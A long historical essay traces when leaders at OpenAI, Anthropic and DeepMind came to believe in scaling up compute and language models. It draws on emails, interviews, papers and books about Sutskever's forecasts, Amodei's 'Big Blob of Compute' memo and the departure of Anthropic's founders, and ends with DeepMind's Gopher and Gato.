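| Convincing chatbots | July 2020 | Nearly right; Google's experimental Meena held sensible conversations in January 2020, and ChatGPT followed in November 2022 |
| No program passes the Turing test, in which a judge must tell a machine from a person | July 2020 | Right |
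| Hardware ten times faster every year | 2021 or 2022 | Wrong; chips improved far more slowly |
| Enough compute overnight for a chance of AGI | July 2021 at the earliest | Not testable, since nobody knows how much is enough |
| The right algorithm for AGI | July 2023 to July 2025 at the earliest | Disputed; in 2026 people still disagreed about whether any system qualified as AGI |

His shorter forecasts were optimistic too. In June he predicted that the one-player Dota game would take a month. It took two, and OpenAI's bot beat the best human players on 11 August. He promised that within six months a robotic hand would solve a Rubik's cube, spin a pen or rotate a pair of balls. OpenAI demonstrated a hand solving the cube in October 2019. He also wrote that by the end of August 2017 OpenAI would "completely solve" adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network.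 Researchers have still not solved them.

Sutskever was mostly right about which on-screen tasks machines would master, but his timing was off by years. He was most wrong about robotics, in which OpenAI was investing heavily. Among the advances he predicted, he was most accurate about chatbots, which were not part of his plan for reaching AGI.

No one can check the cost estimate until people agree that someone has built AGI, but OpenAI stopped treating $10 billion as a limit. Altman said in 2024 that he did not care whether the company spent $500 million or $50 billion a year, so long as it could pay the bills and was "making AGI" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI has since committed to spending $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud, though that money also pays for running products.

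### What OpenAI told the public in May 2018

On 16 May 2018, ten months after the July email, OpenAI published much of the reasoning about hardware in *AI and compute* (2018). Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez wrote it, according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018). They estimated how much compute had gone into training well-known systems, either by counting the operations in the network or by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the days of training. Their chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, starts with a 2012 image classifier that Sutskever had helped build and ends with DeepMind's 2017 Go program. In those years the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000 times, doubling every 3.4 months.

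A machine that performs a thousand trillion operations per second could have trained AlexNet in about eight minutes, but would have needed between four and five years for the largest run on the chart. Amodei and Hernandez gave the same turning point as Sutskever. They wrote that until 2016, diminishing returns had limited the value of adding chips to a run, and that new methods in 2016 and 2017 then greatly raised the limit.

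In his email, Sutskever had expected faster chips to deliver a tenfold gain each year. Amodei and Hernandez also found growth of about ten times a year, but attributed it mainly to researchers using more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Growth of that kind can continue only while there is money to fund it. They thought spending could rise much further, because the largest runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware.

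Their appendix allows a rough check on the rule that breakthroughs take seven to ten days to train. AlexNet took five to six days on two GPUs, and a 2014 translation system took ten days on eight. Sutskever had worked on both. Two later systems he had not worked on took about a month each, so the rule may have partly reflected his own experience. The appendix also lists recent advances that needed little compute, including the transformer, from June 2017. By their estimate, the same imaginary machine would have trained it in a little over two hours.

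The post is much more cautious than the email. Amodei and Hernandez wrote that within many fields more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance", but that massive compute sometimes only exposes the weaknesses of current algorithms. They thought it a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon, and urged people to prepare for "systems far outside today's capabilities". They did not mention AGI or give a cost or date for it.

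An attentive outsider could therefore learn in May 2018 that compute was growing extremely fast and that OpenAI took this seriously. They would not have learned what Sutskever had told Musk, that a few years of such growth might be enough for AGI. In a January 2016 email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sutskever had written that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. But his forecast was speculative, and Amodei and Hernandez may not have agreed with it.

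Readers had good reasons to doubt that the trend would last. Within two months, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing at such a rate would soon become unaffordable. A later LessWrong post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, estimated that the compute in the largest training run had less than doubled between 2018 and 2021. At one doubling every 3.4 months, it would have doubled about ten times. The doubters were right about those three years, even though GPT-3 came out during them.

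### Doubts among people who had seen the work

Not everyone at OpenAI shared Sutskever's confidence. Josh Achiam, now its chief futurist, described a staff meeting in February 2018 at which he challenged Musk for wanting to race towards AGI. "We didn't at the time know what exact technical path would lead to AGI," he testified. He added that they could not tell whether it was science fiction to imagine leaving a system running overnight and finding a superintelligence in the morning. Seven months before the meeting, Sutskever had described almost the same scenario to Musk as a serious possibility. Achiam was recalling the meeting long afterwards and has a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million, but his account is more believable because it does not credit the company with foresight.

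Microsoft's executives were even more doubtful. OpenAI had been renting Microsoft's computers at a steep discount, and after the Dota victory of August 2017 Altman asked for more. He told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the five-player game would lead to "major new breakthroughs" but needed compute worth about $300 million at list prices, PC Gamer reported. The discussion ran until January 2018, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026).

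The sharpest doubts about AGI came at the end of that exchange. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, wrote in January 2018 that he had visited OpenAI about a year before and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI", according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. The newsletter doesn't date this remark, but quotes it alongside his complaint that OpenAI treated Microsoft like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", which GeekWire dates to January 2018. Musk's lawyers relied on a different email, from 7 March 2018, in which Scott wondered whether OpenAI's donors knew of its commercial plans.

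These were private judgements by technically trained people who had some access to OpenAI, so they were not public posturing. They are limited as evidence, though, because Shum's visit took place around the start of 2017, probably before the Dota results had changed minds at OpenAI, and because buyers and sellers arguing over a discount tend to disagree about what the work is worth. Nadella was less dismissive. He wrote that he could not tell what research OpenAI was doing, but that it was clearly pushing AI further than Microsoft's own teams or its other customers. Microsoft turned the request down, and OpenAI took the Dota project to Google's cloud.

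Eighteen months later Microsoft invested $1 billion. In June 2019 Scott told Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" when he compared Google's ability to train models with Microsoft's, and that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of machine learning scale". Gates wanted the company to build its own AI instead. Nadella testified that he and Scott decided to invest because they found OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models more promising than the alternatives. By that account, Microsoft paid for research that was not part of Sutskever's July 2017 plan.

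## What do Anthropic's founders say they believed, and does the record bear them out?

Dario Amodei says he believed in scaling by 2017 and that he and the colleagues who later founded Anthropic had to persuade OpenAI's leaders of it. The record partly supports him. Before 2018 he had seen more data and compute improve several kinds of system, but by his own account he gave general AI only about even odds in 2019. OpenAI's leaders may have needed persuading about language models, but not about compute, which Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman were already asking Elon Musk to pay for in 2017.

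### The "Big Blob of Compute" memo

Amodei's main evidence for an early date is an internal document that he titled "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it from memory in 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. The memo's claim, as he tells it, was that clever new techniques matter very little and that progress depends on a short list of ingredients. He thinks he listed seven. The first five were:

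1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, which should cover a broad range of material
4. the length of training
5. an objective (the score that training tries to improve) that can "scale to the moon", meaning that a model can go on improving at it more or less without limit

The other two concerned numerical stability. The numbers inside a large network can grow or shrink out of control during training, and engineers have to prevent this or the extra compute goes to waste.

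Amodei gave two examples of a suitable objective, predicting the next token and the reward in reinforcement learning. The memo therefore covered much more than language models. OpenAI was also working on robotics and Dota at the time, and other researchers treated reasoning as a separate problem that needed its own methods. Amodei claimed that the same ingredients would work for all of these, so someone could have agreed with every item on the list and still spent the compute on robotics.

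This is bolder than Sutskever's email of July 2017, which listed several ideas that the field still lacked. But the fifth ingredient leaves room for new ideas, because finding an objective that keeps working at any scale may be as hard as finding a new algorithm. Amodei and his co-authors warned in the GPT-3 paper that predicting text might not be enough. The design of the network mattered too. In an earlier interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), Amodei said that the network types used before the transformer might have improved at a different rate, since they have trouble looking far back in a text.

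### When did he write it?

Amodei places the memo in 2017, but he told Patel that "GPT-1 had just come out" when he wrote it, and OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. He may have meant that the results had reached him, since he told another podcaster, Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), that he first saw them in 2017. GPT-1 is a transformer, a design that Google researchers published in June 2017, so its creator at OpenAI, Alec Radford, could have had early results by the end of that year. Colleagues would have seen them months before the public did.

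He also recalls that "The Bitter Lesson" came out "a couple years later". That essay, by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, argues that general methods that exploit more compute end up beating human ingenuity. It came out in March 2019, which fits a memo from late 2017 better than one from the summer of 2018. Without a dated copy, the most likely date for the memo is between mid-2017 and mid-2018.

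His memory of the contents may also have changed. Amodei told Patel that GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of fiction and did not generalise well, and that wider ability appeared only with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on web pages linked from Reddit. The third item on his list is the need for broad data. Either he saw that need before the GPT-2 results, or he now remembers the list as including a lesson he learned later.

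Even the earliest possible date doesn't put Amodei clearly ahead of Sutskever, who had set out his own case for compute by July 2017. Amodei himself told Fridman that Sutskever "might've been the first one" to hold such views.

### One believer, several dates

Amodei trained in biophysics before taking his first job in AI, in November 2014, in Baidu's speech recognition group, which had plenty of data and GPUs and wanted the best system it could build. He tried adding layers to the network, training it for longer and giving it more data, and each change helped. He told Patel in 2023 that a postdoctoral researcher would have been under pressure to invent something clever instead. He assumed at first that the pattern held only for speech. He admitted to Fridman that he had not measured it precisely, although the group's published paper reported how error fell with more training data. Greg Diamos,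 a colleague there, told Big Technology that the pattern was the most significant discovery he had seen in his life.

At OpenAI, Amodei saw the same pattern in Dota and in robotics. He thought progress in robotics, which many people treated as a counterexample, was slow because data was scarce, and that the trend was the same within the data available. Then GPT-1 persuaded him about language. Radford had trained it to predict text, and with a little fine-tuning it could also do other tasks, which Amodei called "halfway to everywhere".

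In other interviews Amodei gives a later date. Explaining his confidence in scaling in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), he said that "the moment was actually GPT-2 in 2019". Given five examples of English-to-French translation in its prompt, GPT-2 would attempt a sixth. The result was terrible, hardly better than replacing each word from a dictionary. Some people took it for a bad translation program, but Amodei's group saw that the model had picked up a task from its prompt. He gave the same year in a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Nikhil Kamath (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026).

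| Speaker and interview | Whose belief | Date given | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei to Patel, 2023 | Sutskever's | Shortly before OpenAI's founding in December 2015 | Not stated |
| Amodei to Patel, 2023 | His own | Gradually, 2014 to 2017 | Speech recognition, Dota and robotics; GPT-1 for language |
| Amodei and Midha, 2023 | His own | 2019 | GPT-2 translating from examples |
| Amodei to Fridman, 2024 | His own | 2017 | First results from GPT-1 |
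| Jack Clark to Big Technology, 2025 | The founders' | By early 2021 | The scaling laws |
| Amodei to Patel, 2026 | His own | 2017, but "50/50" in 2019 | The memo, then the first scaling results |
| Amodei to Kamath, 2026 | His own and his co-founders' | 2019 | GPT-2 and early signs of the scaling laws |

For three other founders, papers are a better guide than interviews. Jared Kaplan led the scaling study of January 2020, and Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann were listed first and second on the GPT-3 paper that May. They must have thought the experiments were worth running some months before the papers came out, but the papers don't show how far they expected the trend to go.

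Amodei's dates differ partly because interviewers asked him about different beliefs. By 2017 he had seen systems in several fields improve steadily with scale, which is close to the loss claim. He took GPT-1 as a sign that language was the best place to apply scaling. GPT-2 gave him direct evidence for the ability claim, since it could translate although nobody had trained it to. He was much less sure about AGI. In 2026 he told Patel that what he saw in 2019 had left him thinking there was "maybe" a 50 per cent chance, which he considered far higher than anyone else's estimate. He now puts the chance of human-level systems within ten years at 90 per cent.

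He had doubts even after GPT-3. He told Patel in the 2023 interview that in 2020 he thought the models had already captured the essence of language, and he wondered whether reinforcement learning would be a better use of compute than an even larger model. "I was not prescient," he said of this period. This is probably the most reliable part of his testimony, because it makes him look less farsighted and matches the warnings in the GPT-3 paper.

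Two episodes from those years offer a partial check of the founders' account. In November 2017 Amodei told national security specialists in Washington about OpenAI's Dota program and said that specialised AI chips would speed up the company's research, according to the press profile *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*. Sutskever had written to Musk about the same game and hardware that summer.

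The other episode is from early 2016, before Amodei joined OpenAI. He was living in a San Francisco group house with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropic organisation. There, Brockman argued that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers had to tell all 300 million Americans. Amodei and Karnofsky answered that it might be unwise to broadcast the most bullish views, and Amodei thought the government should hear first about sensitive matters such as the speed of progress. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin reported this in a 2026 Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished. If they are right, Amodei took the possibility of very powerful AI seriously before he had seen any of OpenAI's results, and had already considered whether to tell the public.

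### Did OpenAI's leaders need persuading?

Amodei told Kamath that when his group saw the first signs of the scaling laws in 2019, many people inside and outside OpenAI "didn't believe it at all." "We really made the case to leadership," he said. Kamath asked whether OpenAI hadn't believed in scaling laws too, since it took the same path. Amodei agreed, and said his group had succeeded in making that case.

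Taken literally, this claim is hard to reconcile with the 2017 emails or with Amodei's praise for Sutskever. The papers' author lists also count against it. Sutskever co-wrote the GPT-1 paper without Amodei, and both men co-wrote the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers. Amodei co-wrote the scaling study, and Sutskever commented on a draft.

But the emails concern compute for games and robots, and a leader could believe in 2017 that compute mattered without wanting to spend most of it on text. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao describes many people at OpenAI as sceptical about language until GPT-2. When Amodei proposed to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 GPUs of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, many researchers doubted that it would work, and some argued for growing the model in smaller steps. In Hao's account, the senior people backed him. Sutskever wanted to test his own ideas about scaling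 transformers, and Sam Altman wanted the biggest attempt possible. According to Big Technology, OpenAI gave the GPT-3 project 50 to 60 per cent of its compute.

Amodei's group therefore probably won an argument about where OpenAI should spend its compute, and the scaling laws would have helped. Some of the opposition came from researchers below the leadership. Sutskever seems to have already agreed with the group.

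Amodei says that when he met Sutskever, shortly before OpenAI began, Sutskever told him, "The models, they just want to learn." Amodei took this to mean that the pattern he had seen in speech was general, and that researchers mainly had to get obstacles out of the way. But in his February 2016 email to Musk, a few months later, Sutskever still ranked ideas above large clusters. He may have believed that networks learn readily but not that compute was the main limit. Amodei could be reading a 2017 belief into Sutskever's 2015 remark.

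### Why they left

Amodei told Fortune (2023) that the founders believed in scaling, and also that scaling was not enough, because more compute does not give a model good values. He says they left because OpenAI's leaders shared only the first belief. He told Kamath that models that matched the human brain would have enormous economic, geopolitical and safety consequences, and that despite "a lot of language and verbiage" he saw no serious conviction at OpenAI about handling them properly. He decided it was better to start a company than to argue with somebody else's vision.

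Hagey and Jin's article gives personal reasons much more weight. In 2017 Musk demanded a list of every employee's contributions, and OpenAI then dismissed 10 to 20 per cent of its 60 staff, which Dario Amodei thought needlessly cruel. When Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay only if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, but he then learned that Altman had told them they could fire him. Brockman later wanted to join the language project, which Daniela Amodei was leading with Radford. She offered to step down rather than accept him, and Altman and Brockman gave way. In November 2019 Altman told the board that Dario Amodei would become vice president of research, get as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, and agree "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

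None of these quarrels was about whether scaling works. Amodei objected to taking orders from Brockman and Sutskever, who had made the case for compute to Musk. Both sides wanted larger language models, but they fought over who would run the project.

Amodei's private notes from the time point to distrust of Altman. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz obtained them for a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026. According to Tech Brew, Amodei wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". The notes also describe Altman summoning the Amodeis and accusing them of plotting a coup. By this account, he cited a senior executive, who denied saying so. Altman remembers accusing them only of "political behavior", according to a passage of the article that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Amodei was not writing for the public, but he was a party to the quarrel, so the notes are better evidence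 of what he thought than of what Altman did.

Hao's book, which Fortune (2025) cited for the Amodeis' criticism of Altman, connects this distrust to safety. In her account, Amodei's group believed Altman had let them think they had a say in the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 when he had already decided both. They thought running a company this way could one day be catastrophic, given what OpenAI was building. Hao concludes that the split was about safety and also about power, because Amodei wanted to direct AI development according to his own values.

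Safety and control are hard to separate in Amodei's case. He complained to Big Technology that he led the training of OpenAI's models but did not decide when to release them or how to describe them publicly. Who makes those decisions is a safety question for someone who expects a model to become as capable as a person. But some of his colleagues suspected that he was using safety as a way to end up running the company. Hagey and Jin report that when Altman came to his house and asked him to stay, Amodei's conditions were that he report directly to the board and not work with Brockman. Neither condition would have changed OpenAI's release policy by itself, but reporting to the board would have let him contest it.

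In his last weeks he wrote a long memo dividing AI companies into market companies, which try to do good by selling products, and public-good companies, which do safety research and deal with the wider dangers and opportunities of AGI. He put OpenAI in the market group. His ideal was 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market.

### What the new company shows about their beliefs

The founders' beliefs about scaling also affected when they left. One of those who left told Hao that the cost of training a leading model would keep rising, "so if we wanted to leave and do something, we're on a clock". This is also a recollection, but it is consistent with what the group asked investors for. When Amodei and Brown phoned Midha about their plan in 2020, he thought they needed $500,000 until Amodei corrected him to $500 million. Anthropic's first large round raised less than that, $124 million,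 for a company of 15 to 20 people.

Clark told Big Technology that much of what followed felt inevitable to people on the inside: "We've done scaling laws. We could see the path to the models getting good." The sum the founders asked for suggests that they did believe the models would become capable. It is less clear that their investors believed it. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said he had "essentially no data" when he invested, and that he was betting on Amodei more than on the concept.

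### The people who warned also built it

Critics of Anthropic, including some from the AI safety movement that first supported it, object that its founders helped create the danger they warned about. Amodei led the GPT-3 project, and his group made the model about a hundred times larger than GPT-2 when colleagues were suggesting smaller steps. They also published the scaling laws and an account of how they trained GPT-3, where competitors could read both. Hao adds that it is a weak excuse to say, as people usually do, that somebody else would have done it anyway. By her account, no other company, including Google, which invented the transformer, put comparable sums into scaling until ChatGPT showed that there was money in it.

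Part of the founders' answer is that they needed large models for safety research. Amodei had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. He told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model good enough for a real conversation about human values, and GPT-1 was too weak for that. This research made language models easier to steer. It also made them much easier to sell, and OpenAI later used an improved version of the method to make ChatGPT.

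In 2023 Midha asked Amodei how he reconciled scaling models with warning against going too fast. Amodei answered that theoretical work on AI safety, done apart from AI development, had not been very successful, and that the methods that worked mostly used AI itself. For example, a strong model can help researchers interpret the internal workings of a weaker one or judge whether its answers are safe. He proposed alternating between scaling and safety work, so that a developer would have to show that a model had certain safe properties before building a more capable one.

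He also argues that a leading company can change how its rivals behave, which he calls a "race to the top". His example is Anthropic's team that studies what happens inside neural networks. He told Fridman that the team worked for three or four years without any commercial application, and that other companies then set up similar teams, partly to avoid looking less responsible. Anthropic trained a version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it that year.

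These arguments are better reasons to have a large model than to build one as fast as possible or publish the method. In Hao's account, Amodei argued separately for speed while he was at OpenAI. He wanted OpenAI to make GPT-3 as big as possible, to get well ahead of its rivals, and to hold off releasing it so that there would be time to make it safe. The plan depended on control over the release, which Amodei did not have. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a public paper in May 2020 and offered paid access to its models two weeks later.

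## Why were DeepMind's researchers divided over language models?

DeepMind's researchers disagreed about whether a machine could learn to understand the world from text. They already accepted the importance of computing power, since the largest training run on OpenAI's 2018 chart of compute was for DeepMind's Go program. But Demis Hassabis, who ran the company, thought intelligence had to come from acting in a world, real or simulated. DeepMind announced its first language model on the scale of GPT-3 in December 2021, eighteen months after OpenAI described GPT-3.

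### Hassabis's two doubts

Hassabis explained his doubts to the journalist Sebastian Mallaby in conversations that began after ChatGPT came out. Mallaby reported them in his book *The Infinity Machine* (2026), which UX Magazine excerpted.

The first doubt was about the grounding problem. An AI program of the 1990s might store the statement that a dog has legs, but it could not connect the word "legs" with the pixels that show legs in a photograph. Hassabis used to ask himself how much a person would know after reading all of Wikipedia. He thought they would know quite a lot, but probably not what a glass feels like to pick up or why it smashes when dropped. He drew on the view, from a branch of neuroscience, that nobody can properly perceive the world without acting in it.

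He had long held this view. DeepMind's original business plan listed the idea "that language is intelligence expressed" among the field's "mistaken yet highly influential hypotheses". The plan supports his later account of his doubts, and he has no obvious motive to invent a mistake.

Hassabis now thinks that language is "more inherently grounded than we thought". He says models learn grounding from the people companies hire to test them and give feedback, because those people have experienced the world directly. That can only be part of the explanation, because the GPT-3 that OpenAI described in 2020 could already do arithmetic and answer general-knowledge questions without such feedback. A simpler explanation is that the people who wrote the training text had also experienced the world directly. A model may still not know what weight feels like, but it needs that knowledge for fewer tasks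 than Hassabis expected.

His second doubt was about the variety of human life. He told Mallaby that five or ten years earlier he would have called the number of possible human behaviours "semi-infinite", or guessed at something like 10^50 bits of information. The internet holds roughly fourteen trillion words, or 1.4 × 10^13. If his guess had been close, all that text would have covered only a tiny fraction of what people do, so he expected a model trained on it to perform poorly. Since the models can handle most of what people ask, he concludes that human experience is much less varied than he had supposed, with perhaps ten trillion possibilities.

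That conclusion doesn't quite follow. The models' success could also mean that they generalise well, as a network that has learned addition can do sums nobody has written down. GPT-3 was trained on only 300 billion tokens, about 2 per cent of the number of words Hassabis counts on the internet. Whichever explanation is right, he had overestimated how much text a useful model would need, and only training a large model could have shown that.

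Hassabis later came to favour scaling much more. In December 2025 he said that developers should push it to the maximum, because it would be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it. By then he had seen five more years of results and was competing with ChatGPT, so his view in 2020 can't be inferred from that remark.

### Agents that learn from reward

DeepMind also had a rival theory of how to reach general intelligence, based on reinforcement learning, the method behind its Go and Atari programs. In 2021 David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, published "Reward is enough" with Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton. They proposed that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce all the abilities people associate with intelligence.

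Silver and his co-authors gave the example of a squirrel whose reward is food. The squirrel has to recognise nuts, move well, remember where it buried them and outwit other squirrels to get as much food as possible. Nobody needs to design these abilities separately, since each one helps the squirrel eat. They thought language could arise in the same way, because an agent among other agents gains by communicating. A designer who accepted this would start with the agent and its environment and expect language to follow.

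Ilya Sutskever had made a similar case to Elon Musk in 2017, saying he expected competition between programs to lead to AGI. OpenAI then moved most of its effort to text. Learning from reward is harder to apply to ordinary life than to Go, which has fixed rules and a clear winner, and which a computer can play millions of times. Nobody has a simulation of ordinary life that is nearly as rich as the real thing, or a way to score it. "Reward is enough" is a claim about what would suffice in principle, and it leaves open how long the learning would take. Text offers a shortcut because it records what people have already learned.

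Silver kept pursuing the idea. In January 2026 he left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aimed to build AI that would go beyond language models by learning from experience, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026).

### Shane Legg's forecast

Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist, expected AGI in the 2020s long before anyone built a large language model. In December 2009, the year before he co-founded the company, he wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He still thought 2025 was the most likely year, but he gave enough probability to the 2030s to move his average estimate to 2028. He was 90 per cent confident that AGI would come between 2018 and 2036.

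Legg told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he formed the belief in about 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. His argument in that 2023 interview had four steps:

1. Computing power and the world's stock of data would both grow exponentially for decades.
2. The more of both there was, the more a method that could exploit them would be worth, so researchers would probably find such methods.
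3. Better methods would make data and computers more valuable, which would attract more investment in all three.
4. During the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and this would eventually unlock AGI.

This is close to the scaling hypothesis, but Legg wrote in the 2009 post that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle any longer, and that "the main question is whether we can find the right algorithms". He hoped to get them partly from neuroscience. He thought the brain was a sensible design for an AGI, and that scientists already understood its reinforcement learning system fairly well, but not its cortex. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce models able to do the cortex's job. Language models arguably fit that description, but he didn't single out text.

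In the comments, a reader named Carl Shulman objected that to be 90 per cent sure of so narrow a range, Legg needed to explain why other well-informed people disagreed. Shulman said the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum disagreed very strongly. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing gave similar estimates, but admitted that his sample was probably biased.

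Legg's forecast has hardly changed. In 2011 he gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028, according to TIME, and he gave Patel the same odds in 2023. He has since repeated them for "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, with full AGI three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. This record makes him one of the earliest believers in near-term AGI at any of the three companies. But neither GPT-3 nor ChatGPT changed his date much, so we can't tell from the forecast when, or whether, language models in particular convinced him.

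Legg did have a theoretical reason to take language models seriously. His 2008 thesis built on Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of predicting a sequence. It uses every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far, giving the most weight to the shortest. No computer can carry it out, but Legg's supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had shown how, in theory, to turn such a predictor into a general agent by adding a reward and a search through possible actions. So a developer with an extremely good predictor has, in Legg's words, "actually solved a lot of the problem already".

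Silver's theory and Legg's differ mainly in where to start. Silver expected an agent pursuing reward to acquire language, while Legg saw a way to get from a text predictor to an agent. But Legg did not think a larger predictor would be enough. He told Patel that current designs lacked episodic memory, which lets people remember a name the day after hearing it once, and that adding it would require a change of architecture. He also thought that true creativity needs search. His example was AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol. The program calculated that a human was unlikely to play the move, but found by looking ahead that it was excellent.

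### Gopher as one bet among several

Some of DeepMind's interest in language models came from people working on safety. Geoffrey Irving led a team at OpenAI before leading DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*. One of his ideas was to have two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, so that each would expose the flaws in the other's case. This requires systems that can argue. *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022) covers three of Irving's projects that brought such debates closer. One used language models to find faults in language models, and another trained them to support their claims with citations.

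At least one senior researcher, Irving, had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, so the two labs' views were not wholly independent. His career doesn't show how far he expected scaling to go, since a researcher may need large models for safety work without thinking they will become AGI.

On 8 December 2021, Irving helped to announce Gopher, DeepMind's first very large language model, which was 60 per cent larger than GPT-3. In *Language modelling at scale*, Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021) described a series of models from 44 million parameters up to Gopher. Larger models did better at reading comprehension, checking facts and identifying toxic language, but not significantly better at logical reasoning and common-sense tasks. In one conversation, Gopher explained a point of cell biology and gave a correct citation, although it had not been trained for dialogue. In another, it gave wrong answers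 about a tennis champion and a famous equation, and denied being unsure.

Believers and doubters could both find support in these results. People who preferred better designs to bigger models could also take encouragement from RETRO, a system in the same announcement that looks up relevant passages in a huge database while it writes. DeepMind told Fortune that RETRO, with 7 billion parameters, could match GPT-3, a model 25 times larger.

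Fortune reported that DeepMind had done far less work on language than OpenAI, Facebook, Microsoft or its sister company Google. It also reported that some OpenAI researchers expected ever-larger language models to lead to AGI, because most human knowledge is encoded in language. DeepMind's researchers did not necessarily agree. Oriol Vinyals, who worked on Gopher, said that "we don't think that language or scale is the only way to go" and called it part of "a broader portfolio of approaches". Koray Kavukcuoglu, vice president of research, said that making money from Gopher was "not the focus right now".

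DeepMind would not have trained Gopher, a model larger than GPT-3, unless it expected to learn something from it, so by 2021 its leaders must have taken the loss claim and at least part of the ability claim seriously. "Portfolio" was probably an accurate word for a company that was still undecided about the rest. Within four months of Gopher's publication, DeepMind's Chinchilla had outperformed it at a quarter of the size.

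### Gato, one network for 604 tasks

Gato, which DeepMind published on 12 May 2022, applied the methods of language modelling to the games and robots that DeepMind already knew well. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, turned every kind of data into one long sequence:

- Text became word fragments, numbered from 0 to 31,999.
- Pictures became squares of 16 by 16 pixels, read in order like words on a page.
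- Button presses in a game became whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- Continuous measurements, such as the force at a robot's joint, went into 1,024 bins, numbered from 32,000 to 33,023.

A single transformer then learned to predict the next piece of text or the next action. To play a game, Gato is first given part of a successful demonstration, which indicates the task. It then receives a picture of the screen, predicts an action and carries it out, and the game returns a new picture.

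Gato learned by imitation rather than from reward. Specialist agents, most of them trained by reinforcement learning on single tasks, had produced some 63 million recorded episodes, and Gato learned to imitate the successful ones. These recordings made up about 85 per cent of its training data, and the rest was text and images. In this case, the scaling approach therefore depended on the reward programme for most of its data, and Reed and colleagues acknowledged that no collection of recorded actions was as large as the web.

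On more than 450 of its 604 tasks, Gato scored at least halfway between a random player and the specialist system it had imitated. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, while a version trained only on Atari did so on 44. Using a real robot arm, it stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes correctly 50 per cent of the time, about as often as a system built only for that task. Its replies in conversation were often superficial or false. The Decoder's *Deepmind* described it as a system that could do a bit of everything but nothing better than existing systems.

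Performance on new tasks is better evidence of general intelligence than performance on tasks in the training data. Reed and colleagues removed four tasks from the training data, then fine-tuned a smaller version of Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each.

| New task | Did the earlier training help? |
|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Yes, most of all when it covered every kind of data |
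| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | Yes, though training on text and images alone made results worse |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Yes, but training in similar worlds alone was just as good |
| The Atari game Boxing | No; a network without earlier training seemed to do better |

In another test, the full Gato learned to stack a blue block on a green one, having previously seen only red on blue. After training on 500 demonstrations from the real robot and some simulated ones, it succeeded 60 per cent of the time. A network trained from scratch on only the real demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts.

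These results show some transfer between tasks, but Gato lacked the ability to learn a new task from examples in its prompt, which had made GPT-3 remarkable. In early tests, demonstrating an unfamiliar task in the prompt did not significantly improve Gato's performance. It could take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, and a single picture could use more than a hundred of them.

The evidence on scaling was also thin. Reed and colleagues compared versions of Gato with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, and found that the larger ones did better after the same amount of training. The full Gato was about 150 times smaller than GPT-3 because it had to respond fast enough to control a robot. They still concluded that "scaling up and iterating on this same basic approach" could produce a useful general-purpose agent.

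### "The Game is Over!"

Two days after DeepMind published Gato, Nando de Freitas, who had overseen the project from the start, made a far stronger claim on Twitter. He was replying to an opinion piece in The Next Web that compared Gato to a games console storing 600 games, a bundle of narrow programs rather than a general system. He wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

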